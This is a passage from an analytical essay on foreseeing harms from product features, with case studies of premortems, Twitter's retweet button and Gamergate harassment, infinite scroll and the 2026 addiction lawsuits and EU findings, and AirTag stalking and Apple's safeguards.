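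The model's list systematically covered different things from the ones that mattered to the forecasts. The comparison pools all 11 prompts, so it doesn't show how the premortem did by itself. The predicting model also had only the text of each question, while the forecasting model could search the web. But there was a similar gap for 59 basketball games in which the predictions and forecasts drew on the same scouting reports. These results are about disputed questions in forecasts, not harms. Still, a company that has a model write its premortem should not assume that a long and sensible list covers what will turn out to matter.

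### When the launch succeeds and someone is hurt

In a premortem, the team imagines that the project has failed, and the leader's description of that failure affects what people look for. EFCOG's facilitators tell the team that the project went far over budget and missed its deadline, that "lawsuits are flying" and that people have lost their jobs. Apart from the lawsuits, all of this happens to the organisation. This description suits a construction project better than a feature that may work as its designers hoped and still hurt people.

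Suppose the bank's product team is about to hold a premortem on the notes field. The leader could begin in either of these ways:

- "It is a year from now, and the launch failed. Why?"
- "It is a year from now, and the launch succeeded. Four million customers use notes, and someone was hurt. What happened?"

People asked the first question will probably write that customers ignored the field, that it slowed down payments, that emoji crashed older phones, or that a rival app had a better version. Somebody might write that newspapers reported abuse and the bank had to withdraw the feature. So the first question can lead people to the threats, but only through the damage to the bank. In the bank's figures, a man who sends his former partner forty one-cent payments in a night looks like one of the feature's keenest users rather than a sign of failure.

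None of the first four answers works for the second question, so the team has to think about who was hurt, who did it, and how. One person suggests a former partner, and another suggests a fraudster who signs his notes as the bank's security department. The leader can then ask how the former partner reached a woman who had blocked him everywhere else. He reached her because the app does not check for blocks, which an engineer can fix.

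People answering only the second question would also miss some problems, because it leads them away from plain malfunctions, so a careful team would ask both. At Savannah River the silent writing takes up to 20 minutes, so a second round would add little time.

No published experiment appears to have compared these two questions. In the success conditions of the studies by Keysor and colleagues and by Gandhi and colleagues, people explained why things had gone well, which is a different question. Some indirect evidence suggests that wording matters. In a study at Michigan Technological University, where Veinott works, people who imagined a worst case gave significantly different kinds of reasons from people who did a premortem on the same plan. Instructions also influence what red teamers find when they attack a system.

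People may simply think of faulty output first. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 US adults scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Most were well aware of problems visible in its answers, such as made-up facts, but often missed problems caused by how developers had designed and released it. Li and colleagues did not vary the wording, and they studied members of the public, not product designers. But a team that only asks what might go wrong could easily list mostly bugs.

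People can learn to foresee more harms. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that helps people building AI features think about harms. Participants listed possible harms of an email summariser, used the tool on a different product, and then listed harms of an article summariser without help. After using either version of the tool, they named between 2.4 and 3 more harms on average, and the harms were on average as likely and as severe as before. Some participants deliberately considered harms that could occur when a feature works as expected, such as students using it to cheat on their homework.

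Some existing methods also start by assuming success. In the Futures Wheel, a group puts a trend in the middle of a page and repeatedly asks what would happen next. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) adapted it so that the trend was an AI product becoming mainstream. They ran ten workshops with 54 people and found that help from an AI model improved the assessments of a companion chatbot, but made little difference to those of a system that allocates kidneys for transplant. The experiment tested the AI help, so it doesn't show whether assuming success works better than assuming failure.

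Researchers could adapt Gallop's torpedo experiment to find out. They would choose a feature whose misuse is well documented but not famous, describe it to teams as it was before launch, and randomly give each team one of the two questions. Judges who did not know which question a team had received would count how many of the recorded misuses the team predicted, how specifically it described them, and how many false alarms it raised.

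A company could learn something more easily by keeping the lists from its own premortems and comparing them with users' complaints two years later. But people may be less candid if they know a journalist or a court could read what they wrote. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in the US government, worried that the results would leak to the press or Congress, so they held the sessions quietly and kept no written record.

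## The retweet button

Twitter released its retweet button in November 2009 to make sharing easier, and it did. Five years later, Chris Wetherell, who had led the team that built it, watched people use it to harass women in the games industry. In 2019 he told BuzzFeed News that when he saw the first Twitter mob use his tool, he thought, "We might have just handed a 4-year-old a loaded weapon."

### From copying to clicking

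Twitter's users invented the retweet. To pass on someone's message, they copied it into a new tweet and added "RT" and the author's username. RedMonk's *Be Kind, Retweet... On the timeless way of building networks* (2008) described this as a convention that the community, not the company, had established.

Twitter therefore knew about emergent uses and welcomed them. In his February 2009 talk *The voices of Twitter users*, co-founder Evan Williams credited much of the site's growth to uses that its users had invented. Twitter (2009) announced on 13 August that it would turn retweeting into a feature, because copying and pasting was "a bit cumbersome" and not everyone knew about the practice. The company expected that spreading information more efficiently would do good around the world.

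The new button let people retweet in two clicks. Copying and pasting a tweet had taken only a few seconds, but people had to look at what they were sharing and often had to shorten it to fit Twitter's character limit. Other Twitter apps had already removed some of this work by adding their own retweet functions. The official button gave the same convenience to everyone.

### What people worried about in 2009

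Williams, by then Twitter's chief executive, explained the design on his personal blog in November 2009. He listed five problems with manual retweets:

- Readers confused the person retweeting with the author.
- People changed the wording, and spammers faked retweets to make celebrities seem to endorse things.
- The same message appeared several times.
- Some people retweeted too much.
- Twitter could not easily track what was spreading.

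The button's design addressed each of these problems. Users could not edit a retweeted message, and it appeared with its original author's name and picture. Readers saw only the first copy of a message that several people had retweeted, and they could switch off retweets from anyone who sent too many. Williams also predicted that the button would encourage more retweeting and help useful messages spread further.

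The team foresaw one kind of misuse, faked endorsements, and designed the button to prevent it, though it had already seen spammers faking them. The other precautions spared readers clutter and kept authors from being misquoted. None of them protected an author whose tweet reached a hostile crowd, and Williams did not mention harassment.

His post was a public defence of a new product, where a company would not normally list its worst fears. But Wetherell's memory of the private discussions is similar. He told BuzzFeed News that the team asked only two or three times what people would be sharing, and that the question "almost never came up". They talked about earthquakes and other emergencies in which fast news helps. A recollection from ten years later is weak evidence, for reasons Fischhoff's experiments show, but this one at least agrees with the documents. Wetherell also says only that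 the team hardly discussed the harm, and does not make the usual excuse that nobody could have predicted it.

About 18 months before the button appeared, the company already knew that people harassed each other on Twitter. In *Twitter refuses to uphold Terms of Service*, Waldman (2008) complained publicly that the company would not act against someone who was abusing her, and wrote that any growing social network opens itself up to abuse and harassment. Twitter (2008) replied that she had sent its support staff 13 tweets she considered harassment. It called her accusation damaging and said it had only 16 employees. In *Free Speech on Twitter*, a post for the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, Ozer (2008) reported that harassment and censorship had taken "center stage" at the site.

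A week after it announced the retweet project, Twitter described a plan to let users attach their location to a tweet, with two precautions. The setting would be off by default, and the company would not keep exact locations for long. Twitter did not explain these precautions in the announcement, but privacy is the obvious reason. The dangers of publishing someone's location are easier to picture than those of passing on a message.

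Most outside critics of the button raised other concerns. According to Search Engine Watch's *The Williams Defense* (2009), the main complaint was that strangers' tweets would appear in people's timelines. SiliconANGLE (2009) objected that users could not edit a retweet or see how it had reached them. The researcher danah boyd, who had studied manual retweeting with two colleagues, told a mailing list in *Twitter Re-Design* (2009) that the new version did not support many of the practices they had found.

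The closest thing to a warning came on 17 November, within days of Williams's post. In a conference talk, *Streams of Content, Limited Attention*, boyd (2009) noted that people complain that the "wrong" messages spread widely, including inaccurate and humiliating ones. By her account, the audience's tweets became the centre of attention during the talk, and she left feeling that people had laughed at her. On the same day, Parry (2009) reported in *Conference Humiliation* that audiences were using Twitter to gang up on dull speakers, a habit known as "tweckling".

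Between them, boyd's summary and Parry's report of tweckling describe humiliating messages that spread and crowds that turn on one person. Neither predicts that people will use the retweet button to organise harassment, and no document from 2009 or 2010 seems to combine the two observations and mention the button.

### Gamergate

Gamergate began in August 2014, when a former boyfriend of the game developer Zoe Quinn published a blog post accusing her of sexual misconduct. Chatzakou, Kourtellis and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring #GamerGate*, describe how users of the message board 4chan recast the accusations as a concern about ethics in games journalism and began organising harassment campaigns. The campaigns grew to include threats of rape and murder.

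Wetherell noticed because he had a saved Twitter search for the word "journalism". He saw participants use retweets to coordinate attacks on a target and to spread a false picture of her faster than she could reply. "We didn't build a defense for that," he told BuzzFeed News. "We only built an offensive conduit." When he raised his worries with other social media engineers, one said they didn't need to think about it.

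The usual evidence for the button's role is a count by the technologist Andy Baio. He collected every tweet that used either of two Gamergate hashtags over 72 hours in October 2014. Of the 316,669 tweets, 217,384 were retweets, or about 69%.

The 69% share of retweets in Baio's sample was high for the time. Leetaru (2019) reports in *Twitter users mostly retweet politicians and celebrities* that retweets rose from 20% of all tweets in January 2012 to more than 50% by the end of 2018. If they rose steadily, they made up roughly a third of tweets in October 2014, about half of Baio's figure. But Leetaru also found that most tweets after breaking news are retweets or forwarded links, so 69% may be fairly ordinary for any subject people are excited about.

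Not all the retweets were attacks, either. Gamergate's critics also used the hashtags, and Boing Boing (2014) reported that the ten most retweeted tweets all came from critics or satirists. But supporters dominated the list of most retweeted users, apparently because they posted far more often. The two groups hardly overlapped. Of the thousands who retweeted either the critic Anita Sarkeesian or one prolific supporter, only 79 retweeted both.

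Baio also found about 1,100 tweets directed at three of the women Gamergate targeted, and judged roughly 75% of the tweets negative, according to The Daily Dot. That is some 800 hostile tweets to three people in three days, which is horrible for them but a small number compared with the 217,384 retweets. Most of the abuse that reached the women directly probably came as replies and mentions, which Twitter had before the retweet button. Chatzakou and colleagues found in 2016 that Gamergate users mentioned other accounts more often than random users did, and thought direct attacks might explain it.

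Baio's 69% therefore shows that retweeting was the main activity under the hashtags, but not how many people attacked someone because a retweet had led them to her, or how many would have done so if they had needed to copy and paste. To find that out, a researcher would have to trace what people saw before they sent abuse. The attackers also organised on 4chan, which Twitter could not redesign.

Gamergate was only part of the harassment problem on Twitter. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) examined abuse reports sent to the advocacy group WAM! during Gamergate. The researchers could not link 88% of the alleged harassers to Gamergate.

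### Removing reshared posts

If the button did as much damage as Wetherell fears, removing reshared posts should have visible effects. In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this on Facebook during the 2020 US election. For three months they removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of volunteers, and compared this group with volunteers whose feeds had not changed.

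Summaries of the study give different figures for its size. Iyer (2023) writes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that 193,880 people agreed to take part after Facebook showed an invitation to 14.6 million. The R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* reports 7,730 full respondents.

Without reshares, people saw much less political news, and they clicked and reacted less. The R Street Institute quotes the paper's finding that the share of content from untrustworthy sources fell by nearly a third, though Iyer reports a larger drop, from 6.2% to 2.5%. People in the sample also knew less about the news, presumably because reshares had brought them accurate stories as well as false ones. Guess and colleagues were unsure whether the same would be true of all users.

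The two groups did not differ significantly in political polarisation, trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate, or support for political violence. The researchers had expected removing reshares to reduce polarisation.

The study by Guess and colleagues is good evidence against the idea that three months of reshared posts make people much more partisan. It is almost no evidence about harassment, because they measured the opinions of people who see reshared posts, not the harm to the people those posts are about. If 50,000 people saw a retweeted lie about a woman and 100 of them sent her threats, a survey of the 50,000 would still find hardly any change in their politics.

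The design also could not have detected whether removing reshares weakens mobs. Even if all 193,880 volunteers had had reshares removed from their feeds, they would have been fewer than one in a thousand of Facebook's roughly 208 million adult users in the US. Anyone attacked by a crowd in those months would have faced practically the same crowd without the experiment.

A related experiment shows that behaviour can change without attitudes changing. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that researchers cut 23,377 users' exposure to sources that shared their politics by about a third. The users saw less uncivil language, but their attitudes stayed the same. To test for harassment, researchers would have to randomise by target instead of by reader. They could, for example, disable resharing for posts that mention a random set of people and count the abuse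 those people receive.

### Slowing people down

In 2020 Twitter tried to restore some of the friction by asking people who were about to retweet an article they had not opened whether they wanted to read it first. Users who got this message opened articles 40% more often, according to Twitter figures cited in *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022). Sharing unopened links was common, at least on Facebook, where *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) found that people had not clicked on around 75% of the links they forwarded.

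Twitter ran a larger trial just before the 2020 election, prompting people who pressed the retweet button to add a comment and post a "quote tweet" instead. Jack Dorsey, then the chief executive, had told BuzzFeed News in 2019 that this might encourage more thought. Jason Goldman, Twitter's head of product when Wetherell built the button, thought quote tweets were the biggest problem because people used them to mock others in front of an audience.

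Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, and that the two together fell by 20%. But people did not add much thought, since 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word. Twitter ended the trial in December.

The economists Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, independently measured the effect of the extra step, using over 160,000 tweets by US news outlets. Retweets fell by more than 15% on average. They fell by around 20% for left-wing outlets but only 5% for right-wing ones, so people sharing right-wing news were more likely to ignore the step. Retweets fell no further for unreliable outlets than for reliable ones, so the step reduced sharing in general.

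Those results concern news, but another Twitter experiment dealt directly with abuse. In an A/B test, Twitter asked some users to reconsider when they were about to post something offensive, and did not ask others. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) reports that prompted users cancelled the tweet 9% of the time and revised it 22% of the time, although only 37% of the revisions were less offensive. Users who got prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than those who did not.

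So a moment's pause stops some abuse, but not much. The prompt was shown to people writing their own messages, though, and a retweeter may not feel responsible for someone else's. Copying and pasting, which the retweet button made unnecessary in 2009, took more effort than dismissing a prompt, so it may have prevented more abuse than these trials suggest, but no experiment has measured this. During the same election, Twitter also stopped recommending strangers' tweets that a user's contacts had liked, and saw no meaningful reduction in reports of abuse. This weakly suggests that reducing amplification may do little for victims.

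### Whether anyone could have predicted it

I think someone in 2009 could have predicted that people would use the retweet button to gang up on individuals. Email users knew that people used the forward button to pass on hoaxes without checking them and to share other people's embarrassing messages. Web forums had shown that groups of strangers will pick on someone for fun. Harassment on Twitter had been a public controversy the year before, and conference audiences were already using the site to mock speakers together.

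The new design also let users expose someone they disliked to thousands of strangers more easily than forwarding an email did. In the sketch that Twitter published in August 2009, a retweeted message appears with its author's picture and name, and a reply link appears when the reader hovers over it, so each stranger could answer the author at once. A reviewer who had both the sketch and Waldman's complaint had enough information to describe this use.

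Nobody could have predicted Gamergate's pretext or targets, or that it would go on for years. Even the simpler prediction looks easier in hindsight, and the same reviewer might well have predicted a dozen abuses that never happened.

Judging by the surviving evidence, the failure came early in the four questions. Twitter knew about harassment in general, and two or three people asked what users would share, but there is no sign that anyone described harassment by retweet specifically enough to act on. The team could hardly give the right weight to a harm it had not described, and by Wetherell's account it built no defence. If the team had run a premortem and asked only why the button had failed, that would probably not have helped, because the button, as Wetherell put it, "did a lot of what it was designed to do".

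It is less clear whether a better forecast would have prevented much. The obvious remedy, letting authors block retweets of their own tweets, would have stopped harassers from retweeting a woman's tweets but not from retweeting each other's lies about her. A filter for replies and mentions from strangers would have protected her better, and would also have worked against harassers who never retweeted anything.

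Twitter planned to release the retweet button to a small group first, but only to learn how it worked "from a system perspective". A short trial probably would not have produced a mob. Counting hostile replies to retweeted messages after the full launch would have been more useful, since the company had almost five years before Gamergate to notice a rise.

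## Infinite scroll

A website with more posts or search results than fit on a screen can split them into pages, with a "next" button at the bottom of each. With *infinite scroll*, the site instead loads more whenever the reader gets near the bottom. The button was a small nuisance, but it also made people stop and decide whether they wanted more.

Aza Raskin, the designer usually credited with infinite scroll, regrets it. In NPR's *Why infinite scroll's inventor wants to kill his creation*, he compares it to a wine glass that fills up while the drinker isn't looking. Unlike the retweet button, infinite scroll can do harm without any user misusing it. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning is using the feature as designed, and any harm falls mainly on that person. The new use came from other companies, which combined the feature with recommendation algorithms and advertising.

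### Who invented it

Raskin says he came up with infinite scroll in 2006, and a design blog post from that year supports the date. *No more “more” pages?* (Matt, 2006), published on 19 July, described a news reader from Raskin's company, Humanized, that added stories as the user neared the bottom of the page.

But Microsoft built infinite scroll first. In *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing’s Image Search)*, Hugh Williams (2012) writes that he and two colleagues invented it in 2005 for Microsoft's image search. Their version stopped at 1,000 images. It was public by 12 March 2006, when Miksovsky (2006), in *Windows Live image search makes strides beyond Google*, praised it for being much faster to navigate than Google's pages.

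Raskin commented under the July post that his team had heard of Microsoft's version only after building their own. This is easy to believe because Hugh Williams calls the idea an obvious step for anyone who had seen how often people clicked through pages of images. A chronology in the Institute of Network Cultures' *The User Condition 02* also lists a 2005 blog post titled "Death to Paging!"

Social media would therefore very probably have had infinite scroll without Raskin. He may have sped up its adoption, because he says he went to Twitter, Google and other companies and told them it was a more efficient interface.

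### What people knew in 2006

Both teams wanted to save people trouble. Hugh Williams and his colleagues found that users stayed on the first page of results for about 75% of web searches, but only 43% of image searches. One person had gone past page 20 before clicking on a picture of a chocolate cake. In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, Raskin recalls thinking he had failed as a designer whenever he asked users to make a choice they didn't care about.

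Humanized's own text from 2006 is better evidence than this memory, and it shows a second motive. Atul Varma, who wrote it, complained that clicking to a new page breaks readers' train of thought and "gives them the opportunity to leave the site", which they often take. So Humanized knew that page breaks often make people stop, and treated this as a fault to fix.

Microsoft had measured the effect and reported that people who used its Live.com search site looked at more results than they used to. But looking at more results doesn't show that people are better off, because they do so both when they are enjoying themselves and when they can't stop.

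Readers left 64 comments on the July post, most of them about practical problems, such as a scroll bar that jumped as new stories loaded. One commenter thought the pause at the bottom of a page could be useful because it made people think about what they were really searching for. Another predicted that people would lose track of what they wanted and become "Internet zombies, only to wake up long time after they left your site". When someone asked how a search engine could keep showing new advertisements on an endless page, another commenter replied that Live.com already did.

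Two commenters also proposed a remedy, a link at the bottom that would load more of the page only when the reader clicked it. They wanted to give users more control, but the link would also have kept the stopping point.

Research largely supports the remark about zombies. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) cites research in which X's endless feed made people more likely to become so absorbed that they lost awareness and couldn't remember what they had read.

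Research on eating had already suggested that people rely on stopping cues. In 2005 the food researcher Brian Wansink and two colleagues reported that people ate 73% more soup from bowls that secretly refilled than from ordinary bowls. Cornell University later found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct in his research, so the figure may be unreliable. In his account of the invention, Hugh Williams mentions only search data, and Raskin made his comparison with a wine glass much later.

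The comparison with gambling fits today's feeds better than the original feature. According to the University of Michigan's *Social media copies gambling methods create psychological cravings*, Natasha Schüll, who studies gambling, thinks apps draw people into repeated cycles of uncertainty, anticipation and feedback. The next post in a recommended feed may be wonderful or dull, while ranked search results mostly get worse further down the list.

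The psychologist Adam Alter, quoted in BBC Science Focus' *Trapped*, says that ethical video game developers split their games into chapters to create stopping points. He doesn't say when they began doing this.

### Harm from a later combination

Suppose someone uses a news reader to follow 20 blogs that together publish 40 posts a day. Even with infinite scroll, they run out of new posts after 40. The supply becomes endless only when a recommendation algorithm keeps finding posts by strangers. A company has a strong reason to want people to keep scrolling only when it earns money from each extra screen, usually by putting advertisements between the posts.

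Developers soon promoted infinite scroll as a way to keep people on a site. In *Release* (2008), Paul Irish published plugins that let other websites add it. One advantage he listed, quoted in the Institute of Network Cultures' chronology, was that "users are retained on the site far better". According to its description, the WordPress plugin *Infinite-Scroll* "dramatically increases stickiness".

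Reviewers of Humanized's news reader in 2006 would probably have found little besides a confusing scroll bar. To find more, the reviewers would have had to ask who might copy the feature, what they would combine it with, and how they made money. Raskin now admits he didn't think about this. NAB Amplify, summarising a *Wired* article by Rachel Botsman, quotes him on his "naive optimism" that his inventions would not "be controlled by market forces".

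The designer Cennydd Bowles is unimpressed by such regrets. In *From unintended to unconsidered*, he points out that teams imagine millions of users when they plan their servers, but not when they consider whom the product might harm. This objection is strong against a large platform that decides to adopt infinite scroll, but weaker against a small company with a news reader.

Raskin has proposed two remedies. One is a software licence that its owner could revoke if someone used an invention harmfully. It would not have helped here, because Microsoft had its own version and needed no licence from Humanized. The other is a permit that a company must renew as its product reaches 100,000 users, then a million, and so on. The permit is more promising, since reviewers cannot examine a combination before release if it doesn't exist yet.

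The number of users is a crude trigger for repeating a review, because a company can connect a feed to a new recommendation algorithm without gaining any users. It would make more sense to repeat the review whenever engineers make such a connection. Even changes released together need testing as a whole, as OpenAI found when individually harmless changes combined badly in an update to GPT-4o.

### Experiments on scrolling

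Raskin, who admits he doesn't remember the exact number, estimates that people waste about half a million human lifetimes every month by scrolling. If a lifetime is 70 years, that is roughly 10 billion hours a day, or two hours a day for each of five billion people. A figure that large must count practically all the time people spend on social media as waste. It doesn't measure how much time infinite scroll adds, because people would also spend many hours on feeds with a "next" button.

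There is little experimental evidence on the extra time people spend because of infinite scroll. *Design Frictions on Social Media* compares an app with infinite scroll to a version in which people had to react to a post before they could see more. The paper suggests letting people switch back to infinite scroll to reduce frustration. But clicking "next" after every 20 posts is much less demanding than reacting to posts, so it might annoy people less.

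In *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), researchers removed Facebook's news feed for some participants. Among 14 people with usage data, the average visit fell from 72 seconds to 56. Neither the number of visits nor the total time fell significantly, and one participant reported spending a lot of time messaging people instead. Other participants kept the feed but got reminders of what they had come to do. Their median daily time on Facebook had been about 27 minutes, and it fell significantly with the reminders. The groups were too small to show that reminders work better than removing the feed, but the result suggests that a stopping point can help even when the feed is endless.

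The effect may not last. In *Scrolling in the Deep*, Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues (2025) spent seven days studying how 72 people responded to being interrupted while scrolling. They note that earlier interventions worked at first, but that users became desensitised because the interruptions came regardless of what they were doing.

No published experiment seems to have removed only infinite scroll from a large platform and then measured users' mental health. Time spent on the platform is a poor substitute for that measurement, because one teenager might spend an extra hour on recipes and lose only some sleep, while another might see something in ten minutes that makes her hate her body. A large platform could run this experiment by replacing infinite scroll with a "next" button for a random half of a group of adult volunteers, then asking both halves about their sleep and mood after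 six months.

### The trials in the United States

The best-known legal test is a case in Los Angeles. *A Media History of the Infinite Feed* (Guarna, 2026) reports that a young woman, K.G.M., sued Meta and YouTube in 2023. She said she had been addicted to their platforms from the age of six, and that the addiction had left her with anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. *Is social media addictive?* (Hoang, 2026) reports that TikTok and Snapchat settled with her.

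K.G.M.'s lawyers listed infinite scroll as a harmful feature, along with recommendations, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. *Can You Really Be Addicted to Social Media* (Satel, 2026) explains that the jurors had to decide whether her addiction came from what she saw or from how the platforms delivered it. The difference matters because Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers avoided that protection by suing over the design.

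In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million, with $4.2 million to come from Meta and $1.8 million from YouTube. Guarna writes that the jurors also agreed the companies had acted with malice and fraud. In the same week a jury in New Mexico, where Raskin testified, awarded $375 million against Meta for harming children's mental health and safety.

The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

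The companies argue that they do a lot to keep children safe online, that there is no clinical diagnosis of social media addiction, and that nobody can trace something as complex as mental health to a single app. The last point is a good argument against blaming infinite scroll alone. The Los Angeles verdict doesn't settle whether that feature alone is to blame, because the jurors considered one woman's life and a set of features. The point about diagnosis is weaker, since a product can make people lose sleep or feel anxious whether or not doctors call their habit an addiction.

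Raskin told NPR that internal memos and emails made it "very clear" that people at the companies, from executives down, knew what they were doing. He is a campaigner and was a witness in one of the trials, so his summary cannot replace the memos themselves. Memos written after the companies adopted infinite scroll would show only that people continued despite knowing about the harm, which may be morally worse than failing to foresee it but is a different failure.

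### The European Commission's proceedings

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design, including its infinite scroll, broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that rewarding users with new content as they scroll could put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok, which could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover, called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

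In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU* that the Commission told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion. On 6 November the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed of recommended videos, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). A "next" button would slow that feed down but not change which videos it recommends.

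### What the inventors and the adopters foresaw

Raskin and his colleagues failed at the first of the four questions. They predicted that people would stay longer but saw this as a benefit. Within a day of the July post, strangers described the possible harm specifically enough that a link at the bottom of the page would have been an obvious solution. But nobody in that discussion predicted hours of scrolling a day or harm to children's mental health.

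Humanized could reasonably give the warnings little weight, since they concerned a small news reader. Raskin replied to critics that user testing was better than "pontification", and the team added large dates to help readers find their place. But user testing would probably have missed the problem, because a tester who kept reading would have looked satisfied.

Later adopters of infinite scroll have less of an excuse. They could measure how much longer it made people stay, and many adopted it for that reason. By 2019 at the latest, people were publicly debating the harm. Raskin had publicly criticised his own invention, and the US senator Josh Hawley wanted to ban infinite scroll and autoplay. These warnings were specific enough to act on, since a company could bring back the button for loading more.

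The appeals are partly about whether the companies gave the harm the right weight. The companies had a financial reason to give it too little. Raskin says any change that reduces use lowers a company's share price and its employees' bonuses, and helps its competitors. The companies say they have taken other steps to protect children, but in July 2026 the Commission was still telling Meta to turn off infinite scroll.

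## Apple's AirTag and stalking

An AirTag is a tracker about the size of a US quarter that people attach to keys, bags and other things they tend to lose. Twitter's team hardly discussed harassment before releasing the retweet button, but Apple knew before it launched AirTag in April 2021 that people might use it to follow other people. It built in defences. Stalkers used AirTags anyway, and the defences worked worst for people who had Android phones or lived with their stalker.

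### How an AirTag finds keys and people

An AirTag has no internet connection, so it depends on other people's devices to report its location. The Loop's *The Apple AirTag interview* (2021) quotes an explanation of how this works. Each tag sends out an encrypted Bluetooth identifier. Any iPhone, iPad or Mac within roughly 30 feet can detect it and relay the tag's location to the owner's Apple account, where the owner can see it on a map. Encryption hides the location from Apple and from the passer-by whose phone relayed it.

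Apple (2021) announced the AirTag with a price of $29, a battery life of over a year, and a network of nearly a billion devices. Tile, Apple's largest competitor, had at most 35 million users, according to iDrop News' *Domestic Violence Advocates Fear AirTags Don’t Offer Enough Protection*. The size of Apple's network makes an AirTag good at finding a bag on the other side of a city, and also at finding people, because it reports its position regardless of who owns the bag.

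If a man hides an AirTag in his former partner's handbag, her own iPhone will report where she is. If she has an Android phone, he will get fewer updates because they have to come from other people's Apple devices near her. In a busy town he will probably still get enough to learn where she lives.

In *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc* (Chhabria, 2024), the federal judge who heard the main lawsuit calls it "obvious" from the beginning that AirTag would be especially useful to stalkers. Apple relied on an earlier case in which a court had excused it from responsibility for drivers distracted by their iPhones. Chhabria thought the cases differed because distraction is incidental to the many things a phone does, whereas a tracker's only function is what harms a stalking victim.

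### The protections at launch

The launch announcement described features to "discourage unwanted tracking", which Apple called an industry first:

- An iPhone would alert its user if an unknown AirTag, away from its owner, was moving with them. Apple did not publish the delay, presumably to stop stalkers from planning around it. It did say that the alert would appear immediately when the person arrived home or at another place they often went.
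- A tag that had been away from its owner for three days would play a sound when someone moved it.
- Anyone who found a tag could tap it with a phone for instructions on disabling it. Apple could also give the police the account details linked to its serial number.

The alerts required an iPhone or iPad with recent software, so people with Android phones had to rely on the tag's sound and could be followed for three days before hearing it. As 9to5Mac explained, the three-day timer ran only while the tag was out of range of its owner's phone. A woman with an Android phone who went home every night to the man tracking her would never hear the alarm.

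The plaintiffs in the lawsuit allege that the iPhone alerts also took 72 hours at first. Reports from 2021 describe the three-day delay only for the AirTag's sound, so the plaintiffs may have confused the two.

### What advocates knew, and whether Apple asked them

Domestic violence organisations had dealt with hidden trackers for years. Erica Olsen runs the technology safety project at the National Network to End Domestic Violence, a US charity. She says in TechYes' *Airtags privacy security stalking solutions*, a copy of an investigation by The Verge, that her group began hearing about tiny location trackers five years before AirTag. Shelters had started searching new arrivals' bags and had found trackers in them and in a child's stuffed animal.

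It is less clear what the makers of earlier trackers knew about the risk of stalking. Many competing trackers still lacked AirTag's safeguards in 2022, so their makers had apparently put less work into preventing it than Apple had.

The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) had advised Apple on other matters but had no part in developing AirTag. When Fast Company asked in April 2021 whether Apple had consulted any domestic violence organisation, Apple declined to answer. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubted that Apple would have made the same design choices had it consulted "even a single expert in intimate partner abuse" (Fortune, 2022).

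MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026) reports that recent lawsuits quote internal documents in which Apple conceded that it should have asked domestic abuse organisations about its policy before the launch. The plaintiffs chose the quotation, and Apple evidently wrote it after the launch, so it is strong evidence that Apple did not ask these organisations but weaker evidence of what Apple could have known at the time.

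NNEDV's comments that same April, based only on public descriptions, are a better test of what Apple could have known. Corbin Streett, a technology safety specialist there, said Apple had pictured a stalker following someone they didn't know, and asked, "what about when it is the person you come home to every day?" Streett also pointed out that a three-day timer would not work against a stalker who lives with the victim.

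### Reporters' tests

Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post let a colleague pretend to stalk him with an AirTag, and called AirTags a "new means of inexpensive, effective stalking". MacRumors covered his report in *AirTag Anti-Stalking Measures 'Just Aren't Sufficient' Says Washington Post Report* on 5 May 2021, five days after AirTags went on sale.

Kashmir Hill of The New York Times later planted seven trackers, including three AirTags and three Tiles, on her husband and among his things, with his consent. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she agreed with critics that Apple's safeguards weren't foolproof.

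Each test involved one person followed by a cooperative colleague or spouse, so neither gives a detection rate. Real victims reported widely varying delays. *Apple AirTags Are Being Used to Track People and Cars* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an account of a woman whose alert came four hours after her phone first detected the tag. Other people said theirs had taken days.

### Evidence of harm

The best early figures come from eight months of police records that the news site Motherboard obtained from eight US departments. Schneier quotes them in *AirTags Are Used for Stalking Far More than Previously Reported*. Of the 150 reports that mentioned AirTags, 50 came from women who called because their phones had warned them about someone else's tag. Half of those women could name a man they strongly suspected, such as a former partner, husband or boss.

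Many of these victims, then, were being tracked by people they knew, as Streett had warned. But the records can't show how common AirTag stalking was, because they leave out women who never got an alert or were too afraid of a violent partner to go to the police. They also make AirTag look worse than trackers without alerts. All 50 women called because they got an alert, whereas a woman with a silent GPS tracker under her car has nothing to report. If a stalker switches from a silent tracker to an AirTag, the number of police reports may rise even though his victim is now more likely to catch him.

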